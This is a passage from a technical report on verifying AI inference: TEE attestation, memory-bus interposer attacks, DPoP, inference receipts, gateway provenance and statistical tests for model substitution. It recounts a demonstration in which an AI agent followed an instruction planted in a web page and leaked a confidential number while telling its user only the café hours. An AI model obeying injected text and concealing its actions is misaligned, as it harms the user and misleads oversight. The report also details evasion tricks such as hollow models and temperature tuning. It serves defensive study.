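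*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) lists designs that check the evidence only once, when the server applies for its certificate, and then rely on a long-lived key. A thief who copies that key can keep using it long after the check. Short-lived certificates and fresh evidence for each connection both limit this damage.

### Leaks from approved software

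A service can pass every attestation check and still leak secrets. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with an AI agent running in a confidential virtual machine. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The agent fetched a web page that contained an instruction to send the number to another address. It sent the number, and its reply to the user gave only the opening hours.

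Side channels can also leak data between users. A server may cache its intermediate work on one prompt and reuse it for another that begins the same way. The second answer then starts sooner, which can reveal that someone else has sent the same opening words. Shiina and colleagues prevent this by keeping each user's cache separate. They leave timing and processor-level side channels outside their threat model, and NVIDIA also excludes side channels from what its architecture protects against.

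Attestation can't be trusted if the verifier is compromised. Someone who can edit the reference values can approve malicious software, which will then pass the check with genuine evidence from the hardware. Cohere makes such edits easier to spot by publishing its policies as signed releases recorded in a public log. For deployments on Intel hardware, the verifier is Intel Trust Authority. Customers can ask Intel to prove that it runs unmodified code inside SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs.

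An attacker who compromises the build system can make it produce a malicious image, which the operator will then measure and approve. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds as one defence, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the result matches the published program. They also recommend removing unnecessary third-party code from the image, since a flaw in any library could expose the decrypted weights.

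### Physical attacks on the memory bus

In late 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a server's memory module and its slot. All three exploited the fact that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which lets an observer recognise repeated values without knowing the encryption key.

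**Battering RAM** is an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. According to KU Leuven, its interposer cost less than €50 and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the board grounds two address lines on DDR4 memory after the server's start-up checks. Two addresses then lead to the same memory cell, which lets the attacker copy encrypted data. The researchers could read and write memory protected by SGX, and they falsified attestation for SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines.

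**WireTap**, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read memory traffic without altering it. The researchers built a dictionary that linked ciphertexts to their plaintext values (Intel, 2025). They used it to extract a machine's SGX attestation key with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the attack took 45 minutes.

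**TEE.fail** (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to newer servers with DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. The researchers also modified the server's operating system to steer the protected data towards the memory module they were watching, so the attacker needs administrator control as well as physical access.

Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. An elliptic-curve signature uses a secret one-time number *k*, and the signing program processes *k* a few bits at a time by looking up entries in a table. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the program wrote the table, then matched the entries it read back, which revealed *k*. The signature itself consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *z* is the hash of the signed message and *n* the size of the group used by the curve, the private key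 *d* follows from

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r* (mod *n*)

The machine had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. With its key, the researchers could sign evidence for software that ran with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking into the GPU's memory. As a result, a language-model application passed both the CPU and GPU checks while running entirely outside a TEE. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine despite a newer feature that hides ciphertext from the host.

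If a model owner's key broker accepts any up-to-date Intel machine, an attacker with physical access to one server elsewhere can forge the evidence and obtain the model key without going near the owner's data centre.

AMD considers physical attacks like these out of scope and plans no mitigation (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also considers them out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and it told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update couldn't change the memory encryption. For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires a TEE that resists physical attacks, so an operator can't reach those levels by relying on these processors alone.

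Until the hardware changes, the practical defence is to accept only machines in places the model owner trusts. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches the one in the certificate. A forged report from an attacker's own machine fails this check because Intel's endorsement ties the stolen key to that machine's processor.

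Intel and AMD offer similar schemes, but each covers only the company's own processors, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers. None of these schemes stops a technician inside the trusted data centre from installing an interposer. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff as possible attackers and warns that the attack may leave no trace.

### What the checks cost

Verifying the evidence is quick. Sakurai's extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds on a TDX machine, 36 per cent of the ordinary verification time, which implies a baseline of about 14 milliseconds. For SGX, with a remote Microsoft service as the verifier, the check added 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5 per cent, which implies a baseline of about 120 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time needed to produce and send the evidence, but the total is still far less than the time needed to hash a large model.

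Shiina and colleagues served Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode and gave an agent 723 tasks. The average task took 153.66 seconds, rising 0.44 per cent to 154.34 seconds when the system also recorded every outgoing disclosure in a protected log. Both runs used confidential mode, so the 0.44 per cent measures the slowdown from the log, not from the mode itself.

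The overhead of confidential mode depends largely on how much data moves between the CPU and GPU, because the system has to encrypt that traffic. Long calculations inside the GPU can hide much of the overhead, while small models, short requests and frequent transfers make it more noticeable. Operators should therefore test their own model and traffic on the same GPU with confidential mode on and off, comparing both the delay before the first token and the total throughput. They should time a cold start separately, because that is when the server moves all the weights to the GPU.

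## Authenticating each request and signing each answer

A model service that has passed its start-up checks holds a credential, such as an SVID. The insurer's software can establish three facts when it connects to that service, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which model service is this? | The service's credential, presented when the connection opens | Covers only the far end of the connection, which may be a gateway |
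| Which caller is this? | A client certificate, or a token that needs the caller's private key | Identifies an account or program, not its purpose |
| Which model produced this answer? | An inference receipt | Depends on the honesty of the software that signs it |

Mutual TLS can settle the first two questions for the length of one connection. In ordinary HTTPS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and each side signs part of the handshake to show that it holds the matching private key. The insurer's software can then require a certificate that names the approved deployment, and the service can require one that names the insurer.

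A saved transcript of the TLS connection is not useful evidence, because both ends protect the data with the same session keys and either could have invented the transcript. If the insurer and the provider later disagree about the answer a policyholder received from the model, a signed receipt is much better evidence than a TLS log.

### Credentials that a thief can't reuse

An API key works for anyone who has it until somebody revokes it. Every request carries the key, so copies tend to end up in configuration files and gateway logs. Sharif's draft cites a March 2026 incident in which a compromised Python package with 97 million monthly downloads intercepted credentials for AI services.

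A short expiry time limits the damage, but it is safer to use a token that works only together with a private key that the caller never sends. One version ties the token to the client's TLS certificate. Another is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an IETF standard from 2023, in which the caller signs a small proof for each request. An exchange with DPoP could run as follows:

1. The insurer's software generates a key pair, identifies itself to a token service and signs a proof with the new private key.
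2. The token service issues a ten-minute token that contains a hash of the public key.
3. The software opens a TLS connection to the model service and checks that the service's certificate names the approved deployment.
4. It sends the policyholder's question with the token, a random nonce for the receipt and a new proof. The proof contains the public key, the request's method and address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token.
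5. The service checks the token's signature and expiry. It compares the public key in the proof with the hash in the token, verifies the proof and rejects any ID that it has already seen.
6. The service runs the model and returns the answer with a receipt that contains the nonce.

An attacker who copies the token and proof from a log can't reuse the proof, because the service has already seen its ID, and can't sign a new one. An attacker who runs code on the insurer's server is harder to stop, because that code can use the insurer's software to sign new proofs. DPoP also doesn't sign the request body, so an intermediary that decrypts the traffic could change the question and forward it with the valid proof. The input hash in the receipt would expose that change.

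Large providers support some of this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a survey of controls on running models, lists mutual TLS, OpenID Connect (a standard for identity tokens) and IP allowlists among OpenAI's options for enterprise customers. An operator that has to keep using API keys can at least add an IP allowlist, so that a stolen key won't work from an unlisted network.

### What goes into a receipt

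*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a receipt format for a single request that one model processes inside a TEE. Sharif proposes a signature on each output as the last link in a chain of records that begins with the training data. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, so neither is an adopted standard. The July version of AIR expires on 6 January 2027.

| Content | AIR | Sharif's draft |
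|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the model files, name, version | Hash of the weights, name, version |
| Input | Hash of the request | Hash of the prompt (optional) |
| Output | Hash of the response | Hash of the output |
| Deployment | Hash of the hardware attestation document, plus measurements | Deployment name, which leads to a separate signed record |
| Nonce | Optional, chosen by the party checking the receipt | Unique per request; the draft doesn't specify who chooses it |
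| Time | When the inference finished, by the service's clock | Timestamp, with a recommended window of 300 seconds |
| Signature | Ed25519 | ECDSA P-256 |

AIR allows three ways of computing the model hash. Two cover only weight files, and the third hashes a manifest, which can include the tokenizer and configuration. The third is the best choice for an operator who already has a signed manifest, because a customer can then compare the receipt directly with the approved record.

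AIR has no field for the temperature or random seed. Tsyrulnikov lists them as candidates for a later version but warns that numerical noise on GPUs would generally prevent a verifier from confirming that the service had applied them.

A receipt contains hashes instead of text, which protects long questions and answers better than short ones. Anyone who sees the receipt for a yes-or-no answer can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but then the verifier needs that value too.

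Signing adds very little running time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* compares a fresh hardware attestation for each record with a signing key that the TEE generates and the hardware attests once. In a question-answering test on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, hardware attestation added 0.07 to 0.13 per cent to the running time and the signing key added 0.003 to 0.005 per cent. Hashing the weights took about a minute, but the system did it only once, at start-up, so the model hash in every later record describes only the weights as loaded.

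### Checking a receipt

Under AIR, a verifier checks the receipt's format and size, then its signature, and only then reads the fields. It rejects a receipt with missing or unknown fields. Finally, it applies its own policy. The insurer's policy might require the right nonce, the approved model hash, a recent timestamp and a receipt ID it hasn't seen before. The insurer should also hash its own copies of the question and answer and compare those hashes with the ones in the receipt.

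So far, this shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the receipt. To show that the signature came from approved software in a TEE, the verifier has to obtain the attestation document, check it as a key broker would, and confirm that:

- the document's hash matches the one in the receipt;
- the document contains the public key that verifies the receipt;
- the measurements in the receipt equal those in the document.

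If the verifier skips the public-key check, an attacker who has extracted the signing key can pair it with a genuine attestation document from a different machine. On Intel TDX, AIR makes the measurements that identify the application optional, and the signing software selects which to include. A verifier that compares only the measurements it receives could therefore accept a receipt that identifies the platform but not the program running on it.

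Tsyrulnikov rates the reference software as a demonstration. It performs the full check only on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and the test there used a machine without a GPU. On TDX, the receipt points to an attestation document from start-up, while a separate attestation document carries the signing key. AIR's rules treat such a receipt as a signed log entry, not as proof of a TEE. Even on a machine with a confidential H100, an AIR receipt covers only the CPU side, so the customer has to check the GPU evidence separately. An operator serving a large language model can't yet get a fully checked receipt from this software.

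Sharif's procedure is simpler. The client reads a key ID from the response headers, downloads the provider's public keys from a fixed web address, rebuilds the signed data and verifies the signature. However, the signed data includes the model version and deployment name, which the proposed headers omit. The draft also doesn't specify how to serialise the data, so two correct programs could produce different bytes and get different results when verifying the same signature.

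Under Sharif's revocation rule, clients must reject everything signed with a revoked key, even receipts signed before the key was stolen. An insurer that may need its receipts in a dispute should therefore get an independent timestamp for each one when it arrives.

### Streamed answers

Chat services usually stream an answer piece by piece, and the server can't hash the whole answer until the last piece is ready. HTTP headers go out before the text, so they can't carry the signature. Sharif's draft puts the signature in a final event after the last piece of text. AIR has no rule for streaming, so an operator has to decide which bytes the output hash covers and tell its customers.

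Sharif also lets the server sign individual pieces with a running hash. If *c*ᵢ is the *i*th piece, one way to compute the hash is

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ)

where ‖ joins two strings. A signature on *h*₃ then covers the first three pieces in order. This lets a client check text before the answer is complete, at the price of more signatures.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* avoids most of those signatures. Its runtime encrypts and authenticates each piece of the answer with the session keys, updates a running hash and signs one record at the end. The client computes the same hash from the decrypted text, then checks the hash, the byte count and a completion marker against the signed record. If an attacker cuts the connection early, the client has genuine text but no valid record, which shows that the answer may be incomplete.

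An application can show the text as it arrives, as long as it verifies the closing record before doing anything irreversible. The insurer's assistant might display "Your claim qualifies" at once but hold the payment until it has verified the record, in case the sentence was cut off before "only if you paid the excess".

### When a gateway stands in between

Many customers reach models through a gateway or reseller. TLS then ends at the intermediary, which can read the prompt, change the answer or send the request to a cheaper model. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* cites a 2026 study in which Liu and colleagues examined 428 commodity LLM routers. They found malicious code inserted into returned tool calls, access to planted credentials and one transfer from a wallet the researchers controlled.

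To study leaks along this path, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services in 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake AWS key for an empty account, so any use of the key showed which prompt someone had read. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the case, reports signs of data theft at three or more providers, none of which knew of a breach until Dragos told them. One provider leaked every request that Dragos sent during several short periods. Requests often passed through several intermediaries, each able to read the full prompt and answer. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes months of prompt theft.

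OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The findings didn't show a breach of OpenRouter itself. Receipts wouldn't have prevented these leaks, because a receipt can show that nobody changed an answer but not that nobody read it. Keeping the text from an intermediary requires encryption that ends inside attested software.

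An honest gateway can also make a receipt fail verification. If the model's host signs a hash of the request it received, and the gateway has renamed the model or added a system prompt, the hash won't match that of the customer's copy, and the customer can't tell this from tampering.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* deals with both problems by splitting the gateway in two. The business side manages accounts and quotas but forwards only encrypted data. A small runtime inside a TEE decrypts the request, chooses a provider and calls it. Before sending anything, the client checks fresh attestation evidence that covers the runtime's encryption and signing keys.

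The client also sends a contract that lists the acceptable providers, models and addresses, the conditions for switching between them and the maximum number of attempts. The operator has its own signed policy, and the runtime may do only what both permit. Suppose the insurer requires provider A and allows provider B only after a timeout at A. The client's software accepts a record that shows a timeout at A followed by success at B, but rejects one that starts at B, switches after a permanent error at A or uses an unlisted address for B. A check against a plain list of approved providers would accept the first two of these rejected records.

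The signed closing record contains every attempt, the token usage that the provider reported, the expected charge and the hash of the answer. In one test, the researchers deleted the failed first attempt from a record and kept the successful fallback, and the verifier rejected the altered record.

On a single computer without a TEE, the protected path added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile latency when handling one request at a time. Its peak throughput was about 79 per cent of an ordinary gateway's. In a separate trial on AWS Nitro Enclaves, the system completed 30 live streaming requests. The median wait for the first byte was about 1.3 seconds, which makes the gateway's own delay hard to notice. Each request had only one permitted route, so the evidence for fallback comes from controlled tests.

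The record shows which provider and model name the runtime called, but not which model the provider ran. Determining that would require a receipt from the provider or external tests that don't need the provider's cooperation.

### If the signer is compromised

A receipt can be trusted only if the software that writes it can be trusted. AIR's input and output hashes tie the signature to specific bytes, but they don't prove that the model produced the output from the input. An attacker who controls the signing software can run a cheaper model and sign a receipt containing the approved model's hash, or sign a receipt for an inference that never happened. The attacker can also falsify the time, the counter and a field that marks the service as "production", because the same software writes them.

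The attestation document offers limited help because the service usually obtains it at start-up. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the approved software can use the service's valid key and attestation document. A customer's nonce rules out receipts signed before the request, but an attacker in control of the live service can sign new ones. The nonce is also useless to a later auditor who has no record of it.

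A public log can establish the time and order of the receipts that reach it, but it can't reveal receipts that the service never submitted. A customer can handle omissions more directly by refusing any answer without a valid receipt. Short-lived signing keys and frequent attestation don't remove an attacker who is still inside the service.

### What providers offer today

Ansari reviewed the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock, and found research designs for certifying every output, but no vendor that issues such certificates. Ansari estimates that they are roughly five to ten years away, but expects attested inference sooner, in two to three years, because the hardware already exists and the four vendors just don't offer attested inference through their model APIs.

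Anthropic and Google sign blocks of a model's reasoning. When a customer's software sends a block back in the next turn, the provider can check that its own model wrote it and that nobody has edited it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. These signatures don't cover the final answer or give an outsider proof of which model produced it.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that its answers came from the model identified by a published commitment. FlashProve uses zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation was done correctly. If the proof system is sound, an attacker who takes over the server can withhold a proof but can't make a valid one for a different model. The customer still has to know that the commitment belongs to the approved model.

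Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that applies to computing time, an answer that takes 3 seconds to generate would take about 3.5 to 5 minutes with a proof. With that much overhead, an operator could prove a random sample of answers or the few that matter most, but would still need ordinary signatures for the rest.

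## Testing from outside which model is answering

In September 2026, Anthropic accused two Chinese AI developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of passing some of their customers' requests to its model, Claude, and returning Claude's answers as their own. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The vast majority went to the Opus version of Claude. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi.

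DeepSeek was more selective. By Anthropic's account, it searched incoming requests for text that identified a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged the users of those tools and relayed requests from some of them. Both companies also saved exchanges to train their own models. Customers got the wrong model and also lost control of their data. For example, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company entered internal code and live credentials from several firms into what appeared to be Kimi, and all of it went to Anthropic.

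This is one side's account, and Anthropic competes with both companies. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer an enquiry sent outside office hours, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. China's internet regulator has since opened an investigation into both companies (24 Канал, *Китай почав розслідування проти DeepSeek і Moonshot AI*, 2026).

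A certificate wouldn't have warned these customers, because their connections did end at Moonshot's and DeepSeek's servers. A receipt signed by ordinary software under the provider's control wouldn't have helped either. 林 advises buyers to ask a supplier which companies process their requests and when it switches to another model. That is worth doing, but a supplier that secretly relays requests may also lie about it, so the customer needs a way to test the answers. Some tests need only ordinary service from the provider, while others require the provider to build them in.

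### Comparing large numbers of answers

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, but they follow a pattern. A customer can therefore collect many answers from the service and many from a trusted source of the approved model, and check whether the two sets look alike. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two such tests.

The one by Gao, Liang and Guestrin needs only the text. It compares answers position by position and counts how often they have the same character or token. If *S* is the average similarity between answers from two sources, the test computes

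*D* = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(trusted, service)

If both sources run the same model in the same way, *D* should be close to zero. The test works even if the model's weights are secret. For example, an insurer that buys access through a reseller could compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. But if the developer switches models, both sets of answers change together, so this comparison would miss the switch. Comparing current answers with ones saved on the day of approval would show that something had changed, but not whether it was a substitution or a routine update.

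Zhu and colleagues' test needs a local copy of the model. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones using the local model's probabilities. If the service is running the same model, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. Bunching suggests a different model. Zhu and colleagues reported that the test couldn't reliably distinguish an 8-bit copy from the original.

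A simpler statistic is cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the tokens of the service's answer are, on average, under the local model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can easily defeat this check. They ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.89. The cross-entropy then matched that of the full-precision model, and detection fell almost to chance. Many different processes can produce the same average, so a provider that knows which statistic the customer checks can adjust its output to match the expected value.

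Selective relaying is a bigger problem. If DeepSeek relayed only the requests of certain coding-tool users, plain prompts from a test script would have gone to DeepSeek's own model and revealed nothing wrong. Test prompts should therefore closely resemble real requests and go through the same accounts and tools.

### Replaying an answer with the same random seed

A stricter test checks the provider's output token by token. Karvonen and colleagues call their version Token-DiFR, for "token divergence from reference". The tester needs the model's weights, the sampling settings and the random seed the provider used. The provider does no extra work, because the tester checks the answer itself.

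Running a prompt again and looking for an identical answer is an unreliable test, because answers often differ even when the provider has not changed the model. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A GPU's order of addition depends on its type, its low-level software and how many other requests it is processing. In models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, the other requests can also affect which sub-networks a token reaches. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers.

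Software that always adds numbers in the same order produces identical outputs on identical machines, so a tester can require an exact match there. But providers mix GPU types and write their own software, so a test for general use has to tolerate some noise.

**How a seed fixes the choice.** At each step, the model gives every candidate token *i* a score, its logit *ℓ*ᵢ. vLLM and most other modern inference servers then add a random number *g*ᵢ, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution and multiplied by the temperature *T*:

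*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

The server picks the token with the highest *z*. The choice looks random from outside, but the seed determines every *g*ᵢ. A tester with the same seed, weights and settings can compute almost the same totals. In the experiments, the tester and an honest provider chose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time. When they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible tokens.

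**How the test scores a difference.** The tester doesn't write a new answer, because one early difference could change everything after it. Instead, the tester feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position. This is also cheaper than generating text, since the GPU can handle three to five times as many tokens per second. At each position, the tester computes

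*δ* = *z*(tester's choice) − *z*(provider's choice)

Suppose the insurer's assistant has written "Your claim is" and the temperature is 1. The word "covered" has a logit of 5.0 and a random draw of 0.3, for a total of 5.3. "Excluded" has a logit of 4.6 and a draw of 0.6, for a total of 5.2, so the tester's choice is "covered". If the provider also returned "covered", *δ* is 0. If it returned "excluded", *δ* is 0.1, and a little rounding noise could have caused the difference. If it returned a word with a total of 1.3, *δ* is 4.0, which noise rarely produces.

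The tester caps very large values of *δ* so that a few odd tokens don't dominate, then averages over many tokens. The tester uses honest runs on approved machines to find how high the average can go by chance, and sets the alarm threshold above that. For Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 GPU, the average was 0.00 to two decimal places for honest runs, 0.04 for a 4-bit copy and 0.51 for a run with the wrong seed.

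The detection figures below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The last column measures performance only at false-positive rates below 1 per cent, and a score of 0.5 still means chance.

| Departure from the approved setup | Tokens checked | AUC | AUC below 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 |
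| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Cache of earlier tokens stored in 8 bits | 1,000 | 0.9786 | 0.7177 |
| Cache of earlier tokens stored in 8 bits | 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |

The main result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, roughly the length of one long chat answer. An operator who needs to keep false alarms rare should plan on about 1,000 tokens. Even then, the result applies only to the batch as a whole, because a short answer contains far too little evidence to be judged separately.

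Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change because the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs, which widened the range of normal scores. With the same hardware and software on both sides, it detected the change within a few thousand tokens. Plain cross-entropy detected it even with the mixture of GPUs. Both statistics come from the same pass through the model, so a tester may as well compute both.

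The tester also has to decide what counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same Qwen weights in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the scores diverged about as much as they did with an 8-bit cache. The researchers left those runs out of their honest baseline. An operator who has named the serving software in the model manifest has already made this decision.

At temperature zero there is no random choice, so the tester doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way. They sent each one 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens and compared the scores with those from their own copies of the model, run at several precisions.

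Groq scored between the 16-bit original and a copy with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertised. Silicon Flow's score was close to that of an 8-bit copy, again as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the reference, but it doesn't identify the difference, which may be harmless.

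A dishonest provider could evade these tests by running the approved model only at temperature zero, where the provider expects tests, and a cheaper model for everything else. Customers can counter this by testing ordinary traffic, but the provider must accept a seed with each request and disclose how it samples. The customer should choose the seed, because a provider that chooses it can try different seeds until the approved model gives the short answer the provider wants, such as "no" to a claim.

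Testing live traffic also helps detect selective relaying. If a provider relays a fraction *f* of requests and the customer replays *n* random answers, the chance of picking at least one relayed answer is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent of requests are relayed, replaying 300 answers gives a 95 per cent chance. A relayed answer should be detectable, because a different company's model is unlikely to match the approved model's seeded choices token by token.

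The main restriction on replay is that it requires the model's weights. Customers can replay answers from open-weight models, but only the developer or an auditor it trusts can do so for a closed one. Developers also have reason to test their own services. In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's service kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and nobody caught it for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues haven't yet tested replay with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Their proposed extension requires the server to record how it chose each token. Rinberg and colleagues use the same kind of replay to search for stolen weights.

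### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

When the tester's model and the provider's model choose the same token, the tester learns little about small differences between them. The models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers, differ even when the token is the same, so a provider that records a few activations with each answer gives the tester much more to compare.

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, records the 128 largest activations in the final layer and packs them into a polynomial to save space. The tester runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. Activation-DiFR, the second method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, compresses the activations differently. Provider and tester use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix *P*, which reduces thousands of activations *a* to a handful of numbers *Pa*. The tester then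 measures the distance between the two results:

*d* = ‖*Pa*(provider) − *Pa*(tester)‖

Random projections of this kind compress activations while roughly preserving the distances between them. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR separated a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC of 0.9997 after two tokens, and perfectly after four. It doesn't need the sampling seed, and it matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25 to 75 per cent less data.

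But a fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with a model, not that the model generated it. A provider can run any text through the approved model in one pass, record the activations and send them to the tester. They will match the tester's own activations because the approved model did process that text. Moonshot could in principle have taken an answer from Claude, run it through Kimi and supplied a matching Kimi fingerprint.

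A provider that wants to save money gains little from this, because it still has to run the approved model on every answer. But a provider that wants to insert an advertisement, change the outcome of an insurance claim or pass off a better model's work as its own can do so undetected. Token-DiFR covers this gap because it checks whether the approved model's sampler would have picked each word. Karvonen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods where the stakes are high.

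### Commitments and proofs

The methods above require the tester to run the model, which takes expensive GPUs if the model is large. Cryptographic methods move that work to the provider.

**Auditing a sample of the computation.** In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the activations of every block of layers before it knows which ones the customer will check, so a provider that cheated can't change its record afterwards. The customer then names some layers and positions. The provider reveals the activations there, with short proofs that they belong to the commitment, and the customer recomputes them from the published weights.

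On LLaMA2-13B, an older Meta model, this added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97 per cent) for the provider and about 12 milliseconds (0.12 per cent) for the customer to an inference that took 10.165 seconds. The customer needs no GPU, whereas checking TOPLOC took 71 GB of GPU memory. The provider's overhead also stayed below 1 per cent on three newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

The saving comes from checking only a sample. Suppose a provider has altered one layer, the customer audits that layer with probability *p*, a fraction *ρ* of its values are wrong, and the customer checks *k* of them. Leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the provider escapes with probability at most

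1 − *p* × [1 − (1 − *ρ*)ᵏ]

If *p* is 0.5, *ρ* is 0.1 and *k* is 20, a single altered answer goes undetected up to 56 per cent of the time. If the provider cheats in the same way on ten independently audited answers, all ten go undetected at most 0.3 per cent of the time. The method is therefore better at catching a provider that cheats routinely than one that alters a single important answer.

In Baser and colleagues' attack tests, it detected 96 per cent of attacks, against 83 per cent for TOPLOC. When a provider secretly switched to 4-bit weights, the figures were 90 and 62 per cent. If the customer always audited the layers that most affect the output, an attacker who knew this could escape detection every time by avoiding those layers, although only 4 per cent of the attacks both escaped and changed the output. An operator who wants to know whether the approved model ran in full, and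 not only whether the output was unchanged, should therefore audit some layers at random.

The scheme also depends on a one-time setup that creates secret values, which someone must then destroy. Anyone who keeps them can forge commitments. Several parties can run the setup together to reduce that risk.

A zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation can show that an answer follows from a committed set of weights without revealing them. The customer doesn't need a GPU to check the proof, and numerical noise isn't a problem because the proof system fixes every rounding rule. The obstacle is the computing time the provider needs to generate the proof.

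| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds with 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM | LLaMA2-13B | 803 seconds |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA2-7B | 2,646 seconds per token |

These systems date from 2024 and 2025. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, at 803 seconds per token. This is probably too high, because one pass through the model can check a finished answer. In principle, a provider could prove that single pass instead of 2,000 separate ones.

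### A valid proof for a hollow model

Even a perfect proof does not show what the committed weights are. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a provider that advertises a large model, commits to weights of the right number and shape, and then serves customers with a much smaller model, yet every proof is valid.

The trick relies on how language models combine their layers. Each block takes its input *x*, normalises it, computes something from the result and adds that to *x*:

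output = *x* + *F*(normalised *x*)

If the provider sets the weights in *F* to zero, the block's output equals *x*. A 6-layer model followed by six such blocks is formally a 12-layer model, but it gives exactly the same answers as the 6-layer model. The proof confirms that all 12 layers were computed according to their weights, even though the last six change nothing. The provider skips those six layers when serving customers.

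A second construction makes a model look wider by storing several identical copies of its internal numbers. Copying a list doesn't change its mean or spread, so normalisation gives the same values as before, and the provider arranges the weights so that the copies never mix. This fails if the declared model marks word positions with a fixed wave pattern that depends on its width, but many current models mark positions in other ways. The zero-layer trick works however positions are marked.

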